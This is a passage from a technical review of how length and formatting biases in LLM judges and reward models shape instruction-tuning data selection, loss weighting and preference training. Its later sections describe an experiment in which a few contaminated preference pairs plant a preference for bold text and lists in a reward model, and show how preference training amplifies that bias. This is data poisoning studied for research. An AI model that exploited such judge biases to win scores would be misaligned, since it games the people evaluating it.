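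Knowledge benchmarks avoid the problem because they have fixed answers. On four of them, the base Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1. Fine-tuning on the longest responses or on the best-scored examples added about one point, while fine-tuning on LIMA raised the average to 55.9. By this measure, selecting by length worked about as well as selecting by score. However, the benchmarks barely measure whether the model writes helpful answers, which is what the judges assessed.

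Shen found a clearer advantage on seven benchmarks, where models fine-tuned on the longest Alpaca responses averaged 49.9, compared with 48.1 for the best-scored responses and 46.2 for the full dataset. The largest difference was on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning on the longest responses raised the base model's BBH score from 39.6 to 41.3. Every other Alpaca selection lowered it, to between 31.9 and 36.8. A judge's preference for length cannot explain the result. One possible cause is that short responses discourage a model from writing out its reasoning.

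Shen also checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand. On one test set, the model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses had 151 wins, 36 ties and 65 losses against the model trained on all of Alpaca. A human annotator examined 50 of the wins along with GPT-4's explanations. In four of them (8%), GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. If the same rate held for all 151 wins, about 12 would become losses, and the longest-response model would still be well ahead.

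In another 33 of the 50, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. The annotator agreed that the detail made it more helpful, but this is weak support for GPT-4's view because the annotator could see GPT-4's reasons and the check did not cover any losses. If those 33 verdicts were counted as ties, and the same share applied to all the wins, only about 51 wins would remain against 65 losses, though some of the losses may also have depended on detail. The result therefore depends heavily on whether extra detail deserves credit when a shorter answer already does the job.

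In a last check, Shen removed "level of details" from GPT-4's judging criteria and told it not to let length influence its verdicts. The new verdicts agreed with the old ones 94.17% of the time. Shen concludes that the prompt did not bias the evaluation, but an ineffective instruction would produce the same agreement. A similar instruction had little effect on the judges that Hou and colleagues tested.

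Later work found that correcting for length can change how selection methods rank. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on sets of 5,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, each selected by a different method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on the longest responses had a win rate of 5.86%, compared with 4.91% for Repr Filter, a method that adds an example only if it differs enough from those already selected. The order reversed under the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result for answers of equal length. Repr Filter then scored 9.55% and the longest responses 7.04%, so at least part of the longest responses' original advantage came from the model writing longer answers.

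### Rewriting the longest responses

A long response may still be badly organised or wrong, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest. In the prompt, they asked the model to explain why the response was not good, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure, and then to write a better version with the same content. They suggested it might "adjust the level of details, add bullet points, or use comprehensive words".

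The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results for models fine-tuned on the rewritten responses. Win rates are percentages, and average lengths are in the benchmark's own units.

| Base model and dataset | Win rate, original | Win rate, rewritten | Answer length, original | Answer length, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.16 | 6.00 | 1,810 | 1,732 |
| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 4.09 | 5.12 | 1,866 | 1,289 |
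| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 7.13 | 11.74 | 937 | 1,170 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 4.80 | 8.44 | 1,104 | 1,646 |

With Llama-2-7B and Alpaca, the win rate nearly doubled while the answers became slightly shorter. With Evol-Instruct, the answers became almost a third shorter and still won more often. Longer answers cannot explain either of these gains, though they may have contributed to the other two.

Format bias is a possible explanation, because the prompt suggested bullet points and AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 models as judges. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo favoured lists and bold text. But fine-tuning on the rewritten responses also raised the average on the four knowledge benchmarks to 56.4, half a point above LIMA. Those benchmarks are multiple-choice, so bullet points cannot help a model choose the right option.

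About four fifths of the total gain over the base model came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA score rose from 39.0 to 49.6, while the score on MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites probably taught the model to answer more carefully without giving it much new knowledge.

Selecting by length may have contributed little to the higher win rate. Zhao and colleagues also list a Llama-2-7B model from an earlier project that used ChatGPT to rewrite all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Its win rate was 5.93%, compared with 2.74% for the original Alpaca and 6.00% for the 1,000 rewritten longest responses. Rewriting without selecting by length therefore worked almost as well, although it used 52 times as many examples. Training a model on 1,000 random responses, rewritten with the same prompt, would show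 whether the longest ones were a better starting point.

### Why long responses might make better training data

Long responses may contain more to learn from. Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a language model's internal state as a few active features out of a very large set (131,072 here). Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Across Alpaca, text length and the number of active features had a correlation of 0.92, which Yang and colleagues take as support for this view.

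The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any text activates more features as it gets longer. Suppose that feature $i$ is active on any given token with probability $q_i$, independently of the other tokens. The expected number of different features in $T$ tokens is then

$$\mathbb{E}[F(T)] = \sum_i \big(1 - (1-q_i)^T\big)$$

which increases with $T$ even if the words are random. To separate rich content from mere length, researchers would have to compare responses of the same length that activate different numbers of features.

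Zhao and colleagues also found that, during fine-tuning, the loss fell more slowly on the longest responses than on random or short ones. They interpret this as a sign that the longest responses contain more for the model to learn. But the loss could also have fallen slowly because the text was noisy and hard to predict.

The second explanation is that a thousand long responses contain many more training tokens than a thousand short ones. This could explain much of the advantage over random and best-scored selections with the same number of examples. It does not explain the win over LIMA, whose training examples are more than twice as long as Alpaca's longest.

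Token counts probably don't explain the win over the full Alpaca dataset either. The model trained on the full dataset made three passes through 52,000 examples, so it processed about ten times as many responses as the model that made 15 passes through 1,000. Unless the longest responses average more than ten times the length of an ordinary one, the full dataset supplied more training tokens and still produced the weaker model. Comparisons with equal numbers of tokens, like those of Necula and colleagues, would settle how much token counts matter, but these studies matched the number of examples instead.

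Sorting by length also changes the mix of tasks. Shen found that the verbs "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" accounted for 70% of the instructions for Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses. The test sets used by Shen and by Zhao and colleagues include emails, social media posts and role play, so a model fine-tuned on the longest responses had been trained on much of the kind of writing it was judged on.

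A model trained mostly on writing tasks might be worse at following precise instructions, and there is some evidence of this. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses, and its strict accuracy on IFEval was 19.41%, compared with 36.23% after training on the full dataset. Most of this gap is due to the small number of examples, since the other selections of 1,000 scored only 18.3% to 26.8%. But using the 5,000 longest responses raised accuracy only to 21.99%, the lowest of the five methods tested at that size. Selecting the longest responses also gave the lowest accuracy at that size when the training data came from Evol-Instruct.

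Xia and colleagues saw IFEval scores rise when they took the longest examples from every cluster, though they used a newer base model and compared length with random selection. Clustering also improved results when they selected data by their cross-entropy score, which favours long responses. With OpenHermes data, it raised Llama3-8B's average score from 47.6 to 52.5. In a smaller test with OpenHermes, Zhao and colleagues took the longest responses from each of the dataset's sources, in proportion to the source's size, which raised Llama-2-7B's MT-Bench score from 4.18 to 4.31. A developer who selects by length would benefit from keeping the original mix of tasks.

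Much of the benefit may come from avoiding very short responses. Models trained on the shortest ones performed very poorly on every dataset, and a random sample of Alpaca contains many short answers. Above a certain length, extra length seems to help less. With Llama-2-7B, LIMA's much longer examples did not give better results than Alpaca's longest, and on Evol-Instruct the longest responses beat random ones only slightly. This would also explain why a mild length bias can help a scorer select good training data from a pool full of one-line answers but makes little difference in a better pool.

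### Long reasoning traces

In reasoning data, the length of a trace (the working before the final answer) partly reflects how hard the problem is. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions with traces from a Gemini model and selected 1,000 of them, called s1K, to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest traces, on 1,000 random examples, and on 1,000 examples chosen only for diversity. All three did significantly worse than s1K, by around 30% on average on AIME24, a test of 30 competition maths problems.

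Length still had a role in s1K. Muennighoff and colleagues first removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with longer traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 subjects. They treated length as a sign of difficulty, on the assumption that harder problems need more thinking. They used it only after the other filters, and only within a subject so that long traces from a few subjects could not fill the dataset.

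Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, also found response length useful for choosing questions. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, in most of which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. Filtering questions by the length of a language model's responses to them, or by a model's rating of their difficulty, gave better results than the usual filters for pretraining data. None of the many methods they tried for filtering answers brought a significant improvement.

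A trace may be long because the question is hard or because the model stopped making progress. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined traces from several reasoning models on two maths benchmarks. For a given problem, accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell, and correct traces were shorter on average than incorrect ones. A developer might therefore prefer questions that tend to produce long traces without choosing the longest trace for each question.

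But incorrect traces are not necessarily bad training data. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them in s1K because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the dataset's answers as correct. Training on longer traces can also lead a model to reason for longer when tested. *Z1* (2025) found this effect when comparing training subsets whose traces averaged 2,216 and 807 tokens.

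Removing the shortest or longest examples has not worked well. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, removed extremely short examples and performance fell, which it attributes to the answers becoming less varied. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) filtered traces from DeepSeek-R1. Removing the traces that branched most into alternative approaches improved the trained models, but removing the longest 20% did not bring similar gains.

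The paper identifies redundant exploration by comparing two models' traces for the same problem. If DeepSeek-R1 took many more steps than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons more directly, the extra steps were probably unnecessary. This adjusts for problem difficulty, since a hard problem should require more steps from both models. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) instead shortens each trace during fine-tuning by leaving out the middle.

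## How selection and weighting amplify a bias in the scores

A small length bias in the scores can greatly change the training set, because a developer who selects by score keeps only one end of the ranking. A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how large the change can be.

Suppose that an example's score $s$ is the sum of its quality, a bonus for length and some random noise:

$$s = q + c\,\ell + \varepsilon$$

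Here $q$ is the quality of the response and $\ell$ is its length, in standard deviations above the pool's average. The scorer adds $c$ points for each standard deviation of length, and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to length. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the correlation between score and length is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(q,\ell) + c}{\sigma_s}$$

An unbiased scorer has $c = 0$, but $r$ can still be positive if the longer responses in the pool are better. Selecting by score raises the average response length in the training set in either case, but only the part of the increase due to $c$ is length bias.

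### Keeping the best-scored examples

Assume that scores and lengths are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and average length rises in a straight line with score. An example that scores $z$ standard deviations above average is then, on average, $rz$ standard deviations longer than average. If a developer keeps the top fraction $p$ of the pool and the cut-off lies $t$ standard deviations above the mean score, the average score of the kept examples is

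$$i(p) = \frac{\varphi(t)}{p}, \qquad \varphi(t) = \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. This is the selection intensity, a quantity that animal breeders use to predict the effect of breeding from their best animals. Mean length rises by $r \times i(p)$ standard deviations.

The table applies the formula to a pool the size of Alpaca, with $r = 0.3$. The first two rows use the numbers of examples that Chen and colleagues obtained with thresholds of 4.0 and 4.5.

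| Examples kept, of 52,002 | Share kept | Selection intensity | Rise in mean length (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 9,229 | 17.7% | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 2.44 | 0.73 |

If length and score have a correlation of 0.3, length accounts for only 9% of the variance in the scores. But when only the 1,000 highest-scoring examples are kept, their average response is still longer than about three quarters of the responses in the original pool.

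Stricter selection has a larger effect because a higher cut-off is harder to reach on quality alone. Most examples that reach it have some combination of high quality, extra length and noise that raised their score, and they tend to have more of each as the cut-off rises. The increase is gradual, since even keeping one example in a thousand gives an intensity of only 3.37.

Selecting 1,000 examples instead of 9,229 multiplies the length shift by 1.66 and, in this model, the quality gain by the same factor. Stricter selection therefore doesn't increase the length shift relative to the quality gain, as long as quality can keep rising. If many responses are already about as good as their instructions allow, a stricter cut-off mostly selects for length and noise.

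### Weighting instead of filtering

 Like ordinary SFT, quality-weighted fine-tuning is imitation, but the model trusts some demonstrations more than others. In the approach known as reward-weighted regression, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses to connect SFT with reinforcement learning, the trust depends on a reward. If example $i$ has weight $w_i$ and SFT loss $\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)$, the weighted loss is

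$$\mathcal{L}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose half of the responses to an instruction are short, with weight 1, and half are long, with weight 2. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly will give a long response two thirds of the time. Most datasets have only one response per instruction, so the effect depends on how the model generalises from one instruction to similar ones.

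For any set of weights, the weighted mean length differs from the ordinary mean by

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i} - \bar{\ell} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,\ell)}{\bar{w}}$$

where bars denote averages over the pool. This needs no assumption about bell curves, and it covers filtering too.

A common choice is to make the weight proportional to $\exp(s/b)$, where a smaller $b$ favours high scores more strongly. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, these weights move the bell curve of scores upwards without changing its shape, and mean length rises by

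$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,\ell)}{b}$$

When both variables are measured in standard deviations, their covariance equals $r$, so $r = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$ give a rise of 0.6 standard deviations.

This is nearly as much as keeping only 1,000 examples, even though weighting discards nothing. The effect is this large because $b = 0.5$ is a strong setting, so an example two standard deviations above average counts about 55 times as much as an average one. A standard measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is about 950 for a pool of 52,002. With $b = 1$, the rise in length would be 0.3.

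### Where the bias enters published methods

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) scored about 100,000 examples with a reward model, standardised the scores and multiplied each example's loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the standardised score and $\beta = 5$. If the reward model scores long responses higher, they get more weight in training.

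At $\beta = 5$, however, a correlation of 0.3 would raise mean length by only 0.06 standard deviations. Hu, Tao and colleagues also tested a filter that kept examples with above-average rewards. At the same correlation, this filter would raise mean length by about 0.24 standard deviations.

The weighting did not help the model. GPT-4 rated the weighted model's answers 5.62 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.05 for the filtered model and 6.45 for the plain SFT model. Such mild weights are unlikely to have caused the drop by themselves. The weighted data also included examples from the reward model's preference pairs. If some of those examples were rejected responses, the weights would hardly have reduced their influence.

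A weight can also depend on an example's source. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 conversations with GPT-4 and 64,000 with GPT-3.5. They derived weights of the form $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which rewards good responses but penalises moving too far from a reference model. Every conversation from the same source had the same reward, so they used only two weights, 1 for GPT-4 conversations and 0.1 for GPT-3.5 conversations.

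No scorer evaluates these responses, but a length difference between the sources would still affect training. The weights raise GPT-4's share of the total from about 9% to 48%. If its responses were 100 tokens longer on average than the rest, weighting would raise the mean response length by about 40 tokens.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues also labelled each conversation with its source and gave the finished model the GPT-4 label when it answered questions. The label could pass on even more of GPT-4's style than the weights do, because it prompts the model to imitate GPT-4 alone. Removing the weights lowered the average win rate on three benchmarks from 77.3% to 74.0%, while removing the labels lowered it to 60.5%.

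Developers can also learn the weights instead of setting them in advance. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, adjust each weight according to how it changes the trained model's loss on a small, trusted target dataset. For reward models, this reduced the loss on held-out science and maths comparisons by 15% relative to equal weights. The method needs no quality score, but a preference for length in the target dataset could still influence the weights.

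### Averaging over tokens or over examples

The weight $w_i$ is not the only thing that determines an example's influence. The SFT loss is a sum over tokens, so a long response contributes more terms. Developers usually divide by the number of tokens, and they can do this for the whole batch or for each example separately. If response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and the batch has $N$ examples, the two versions are

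$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)}{T_i}$$

Token-level averaging counts every token equally, so a 400-token response contributes four times as much to the loss as a 100-token response with the same weight and average loss per token. With example-level averaging, the two responses contribute the same amount, and each token in the longer response counts a quarter as much as each token in the shorter one.

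*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, proposes a compromise because its fine-tuning examples differ in length by up to a factor of 100. It scales each example by the inverse square root of the number of tokens the model has to fill in. If this factor multiplies a summed loss, a response four times as long has twice the influence:

| Response | Token-level average | Inverse square root | Example-level average |
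|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 tokens, weight 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 tokens, weight 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows that a long response with a low quality weight can have more influence than a short one with full weight. This could happen with the loss in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies a sum over the response's tokens by a quality weight between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) instead averages the loss within each response before applying a reward-based weight, so length can affect an example's influence only through the reward.

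Long responses dominate a token-level average, but this does not by itself make a model write longer answers than those in its data. Suppose that half of the responses to an instruction have 100 tokens and half have 400. Minimising the summed loss is ordinary maximum-likelihood training, so a model that fits the data perfectly will write each kind half the time. Example-level averaging weights each response by $1/T_i$, where $T_i$ is its length in tokens. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly would write the short kind 80% of the time, and its average answer would have 160 tokens instead of 250.

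With token-level averaging, the model therefore learns the answer lengths in the selected data, while example-level averaging pushes it towards shorter answers, as *LLaDA2.0-Uni* also warns. Real models do not fit their data perfectly, though, and when fitting one example better means fitting another worse, token-level averaging favours the style of the longer examples.

Developers choose between averaging the loss per token and per conversation according to what they want the model to write. *LongWriter* (2024), which aimed to generate texts of more than 10,000 words, used token-level averaging so that tokens in long outputs would count as much as those in short ones. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes two stages of SFT. The first uses token-level averaging, and the second averages per conversation to make long outputs less dominant.

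*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) points out that averaging over the tokens in a small batch changes the expected training target, because the total number of tokens varies from batch to batch. When a batch contains only one response, token-level and example-level averaging are identical. A developer who averages the losses of many such batches is therefore using example-level averaging, even if it is labeled differently in the code.

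In reinforcement learning, example-level averaging can have the opposite effect on length. *DAPO* (2025) found that this averaging led to an unhealthy increase in response length because it did not effectively penalise gibberish and repetition in very long responses. SFT has no such penalty, since it only trains the model to copy the example responses.

### Skewed lengths and other scorers

Most datasets have many short responses and a few very long ones, so the logarithm of length is often closer to normal than length itself. Suppose the log length is exactly normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with the score. The table compares the actual rise in mean length with the rise that the normal formulas predict from the raw lengths.

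| Method | Predicted by the normal formula | Actual rise with skewed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 39,000 of 52,002 | 13% | 11% |
| Keep 9,229 | 44% | 50% |
| Keep 1,000 | 73% | 100% |
| Weight by $\exp(s/b)$, $b = 0.5$ | 60% | 82% |

The normal formula works reasonably well for mild selection but underestimates the effect of strict selection, which picks up more of the very long responses.

The error can also go the other way. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses a low score. Even if its scores rose with length among ordinary responses, strict selection would leave out most of the longest ones. A single correlation cannot describe a relationship that rises and then falls. Scores in half-point steps are also not normally distributed, particularly when more than half of the dataset has the same score.

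The correlation $r$ between score and length also depends on the scorer and the pool, and it can be negative. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, selected 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000 and found that their quality scorer, from an earlier project called DEITA, preferred shorter examples. They countered this preference by limiting the number of examples from each length range. At a selection intensity of 2.04, selecting by this score alone would reduce mean length by 0.61 standard deviations if the correlation were −0.3, for example.

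Two scorers can also select responses of different lengths from the same pool. *ProDS* (2025) selected the top 5% of Alpaca twice, once with IFD and once with its own score, which favours examples that match the preferences of a target test set. IFD selected longer responses. On that test set, GPT-4 preferred answers that were 7% shorter than the ones it rejected, so the shorter selection may have suited the target better.

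A developer can measure $r$ on a sample before scoring the whole pool, and can compare the lengths of the kept examples with those of the pool afterwards. Neither measurement separates the scorer's bonus for length, $c$, from a real relationship between length and quality. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a comparison of fine-tuning datasets, reports that response length had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the trained models' performance in maths, but 0.40 across all subjects. If long responses really are better training data for maths, much of a positive $r$ in a maths pool could reflect quality. But these correlations are across datasets that also differ in other ways, such as which model wrote the responses, so they cannot show how much of $r$ reflects quality in any one pool.

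## What models trained on such data write

Models fine-tuned on longer responses write longer answers, though not in proportion to the length of the training data. Zhao and colleagues recorded the average length of their models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. These lengths appear to be in characters, since Mistral-7B trained on the longest responses averages 937 on AlpacaEval but only 184 tokens on another set of instructions.

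| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 556 | 450 |
| 1,000 best-scored Alpaca responses | 745 | 540 | 502 |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca responses | 1,810 | 1,104 | 937 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 1,097 | 1,197 |

Models trained on Alpaca's longest responses wrote answers two to three times as long as those of models trained on all of Alpaca. Selecting by GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores had a much smaller effect, making answers 27% longer with Llama-2-7B, 12% longer with Mistral-7B and 3% shorter with Llama-2-13B. This fits with GPT-3.5-Turbo having marked down most of Alpaca's longest responses.

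Selecting by score had a larger effect on Evol-Instruct. Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 850 characters after training on the full dataset, 1,156 after training on the best-scored responses and 1,866 after training on the longest. The 36% increase with score selection may have other causes, though, because training on the full dataset used fewer passes and limited each example to 512 tokens instead of 2,048. A model trained on 1,000 random examples with the same settings would be a fairer baseline.

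### Why outputs do not simply match the data

LIMA's training examples are more than twice as long as Alpaca's longest, but only Mistral-7B wrote longer answers after training on LIMA than after training on Alpaca's longest. Llama-2-7B's answers were shorter, and Llama-2-13B's were almost the same length. Evol-Instruct's longest responses are more than twice as long as LIMA's examples and over four times as long as Alpaca's longest, but Llama-2-7B's answers were only 3% longer after training on them.

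A likely reason is that a model learns how long a response should be for a given kind of instruction. If the very long responses in Evol-Instruct answer complicated requests, training on them wouldn't teach the model to write as much when someone asks for a short email. The effect of a length bias on outputs would then depend on which instructions the long responses answer.

The averages also include some answers that the software cut off at a length limit, which Zhao and colleagues normally set at 2,048 tokens. When they raised the limit to 4,096, the average for Llama-2-7B trained on Alpaca's longest responses rose from 1,810 characters to 2,290. Only answers that had reached the old limit could grow, and doubling the limit could at most double their length, so they must have contributed at least about 480 of the original 1,810 characters, more than a quarter.

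At roughly 4.5 characters per token, about 5% of the answers would be enough to produce this increase. Few AlpacaEval instructions need an answer of 2,048 tokens (around 1,500 words), so many of these answers had probably started repeating themselves or failed to stop. The typical answer was therefore much shorter than the average.

Zhao and colleagues use the same test to argue that length alone hardly affects the benchmark, because the win rate barely changed (from 3.16% to 3.11%). But the higher limit lengthened only answers that were already very long, so the test does not show how the judge would respond if an ordinary answer grew from 100 words to 200.

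Answers can also become shorter as training continues. Zhao and colleagues tracked one Llama-2-7B model as they fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions of Alpaca's longest responses. After the early passes, its answers became steadily shorter while its win rate kept rising. They conclude that the model was learning better structure and not just length. It may also have been learning when to stop, which would lower the average length by making runaway answers rarer. Increasing answer length therefore does not explain the rising win rate in this run.

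A model that tends to write long answers can still write short ones. Zhao and colleagues report that models trained on the longest responses remained effective at summarisation, where people want concise text.

### Fine-tuning on clean and biased answers

These lengths show that a model learns a tendency from its training data, but not whether that tendency makes its answers worse. Gao and colleagues studied this question using high-scoring answers with a known bias. They were concerned that small companies often fine-tune a model on whichever answers score highest.

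In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was fine-tuned on 10, 30 or 50 answers. The clean sets used unaltered answers, and the biased sets used the highest-scoring altered answer to each question. The alterations introduced subtle biases, such as verbosity, unnecessarily rich content or an emotional tone. GPT-4o had given all the altered answers at least 9 out of 10, so a developer who kept only answers scoring at least 9 would have kept them too.

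Each model then answered 92 other questions. GPT-4o and JudgeLM, an open model fine-tuned for judging, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o's average score | JudgeLM's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 10 clean | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 biased | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 30 clean | 8.83 | 8.30 |
| 30 biased | 8.37 | 8.43 |
| 50 clean | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased | 8.46 | 8.57 |
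| 1,000 Alpaca and 50 clean | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca and 50 biased | 8.79 | 7.99 |
| 1,050 Alpaca | 8.73 | 7.78 |

GPT-4o scored the models trained on clean answers higher at all three training set sizes, by 0.40 to 0.59 points. JudgeLM scored the models trained on biased answers higher, by 0.06 to 0.29 points. Gao and colleagues think JudgeLM may give higher scores for features such as verbose explanations. Some of the gap could also be noise, because JudgeLM's scores for the models trained on biased answers went from 8.70 to 8.43 to 8.57 as the training set grew.

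Clean data had a more consistent advantage on three other test sets: MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and a set of open-ended questions from the JudgeLM project. On each set, two judges scored a model trained on 50 clean answers and one trained on 50 biased answers, using two scoring prompts. The clean model scored higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons, including five of the six that JudgeLM scored.

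This is reasonable evidence that the biased answers were worse training data, but it does not show why. Gao and colleagues did not measure the length or layout of the trained models' answers or train a separate model for each bias. GPT-4o rewrote the biased answers, helped to select the training data and judged the results. MMLU-Pro and GPQA have correct answers, so reporting accuracy would have avoided depending on a judge's preferences.

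Mixing the 50 answers with 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples removed the difference. GPT-4o gave the three resulting models almost the same score, whether the extra 50 examples were clean, biased or more Alpaca. The Alpaca-only model scored about as high as the others without any of the high-scoring examples, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' conclusion that a few high-scoring examples outweigh a much larger set of low-scoring ones.

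### A few biased pairs can change a reward model

Biased answers made up about 5% of that mixed dataset and had no clear effect on the fine-tuned model. Reward models can be far more sensitive to such answers, and developers use them both to score instruction data and to train the model further after SFT.

Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every response that contained the pattern under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a few contaminated pairs, each made up of one response with the pattern and the same response without it, and always labelled the version with the pattern as better. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tested it on 200 new pairs in which the two responses differed only in the pattern. The table gives the percentage of these pairs in which the reward model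 scored the version with the pattern higher.

| Contaminated pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

Adding 0.7% raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and most of that increase had already occurred at 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs. Bold text needed more pairs, but at 0.7% it had a stronger effect than lists.

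A small number of contaminated pairs can have this effect because only the list format explains their labels. The response with the list wins every contaminated pair, so no finite score gap minimizes the loss on these pairs, and the reward model can keep lowering its loss by raising the bonus for lists. In an ordinary preference pair, the responses differ in many ways, and the reward model spreads the credit across those differences.

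The test also made it easier for the contamination to have an effect, because the researchers had removed all the other responses with the pattern. Real preference data would include some pairs in which a response with a list loses to one without, which would limit the bonus. A hundred biased pairs might therefore have less effect there. But more than 1% of the labels in a real dataset could easily be biased.

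Even without contamination, the reward model chose bold text 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this bias significant, but it is only just outside the range expected from chance with 200 pairs. If the bias is real, it may come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used a lot of bold text.

### How preference training adds to the bias

After SFT, developers often train a model on preferences. Zhang and colleagues write the usual objective as

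$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from $\pi_0$'s, and a larger $\eta$ penalises that distance more.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a reward model in the training loop, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the model unchanged. It generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

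The objective shows how a small bonus can become a strong habit. The model that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\eta}\right)$$

If bold text adds $c$ points to the reward and is otherwise unrelated to it, the odds that the model uses bold text increase by a factor of $e^{c/\eta}$. With $c = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used bold text in 20% of its answers would use it in 65%. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum.

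A model that fits its SFT data perfectly uses bold text as often as the data do. Preference training has no such limit, and it keeps increasing the use of bold text until the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$ outweighs the bonus for using it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with an open version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through SFT only. For the reward model, they used one contaminated with both patterns (0.7% bold and 1.4% lists). They compared three ways of training:

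- **Offline DPO.** The SFT model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst to form a pair. DPO then trained on all the pairs.
- **Iterative DPO.** They divided the prompts into three sets of 20,000. After training on one set, the updated model wrote the answers for the next.
- **PPO.** The model wrote new answers throughout training, and the reward model scored them.

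The table also includes two models from other projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, which started from the same SFT model. Their reward models were trained on more preference data, without deliberate contamination. The win rate is the length-controlled win rate from AlpacaEval. GSM8K tests school maths, and HumanEval tests programming. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate | GSM8K | HumanEval |
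|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.37 | 26.96 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |
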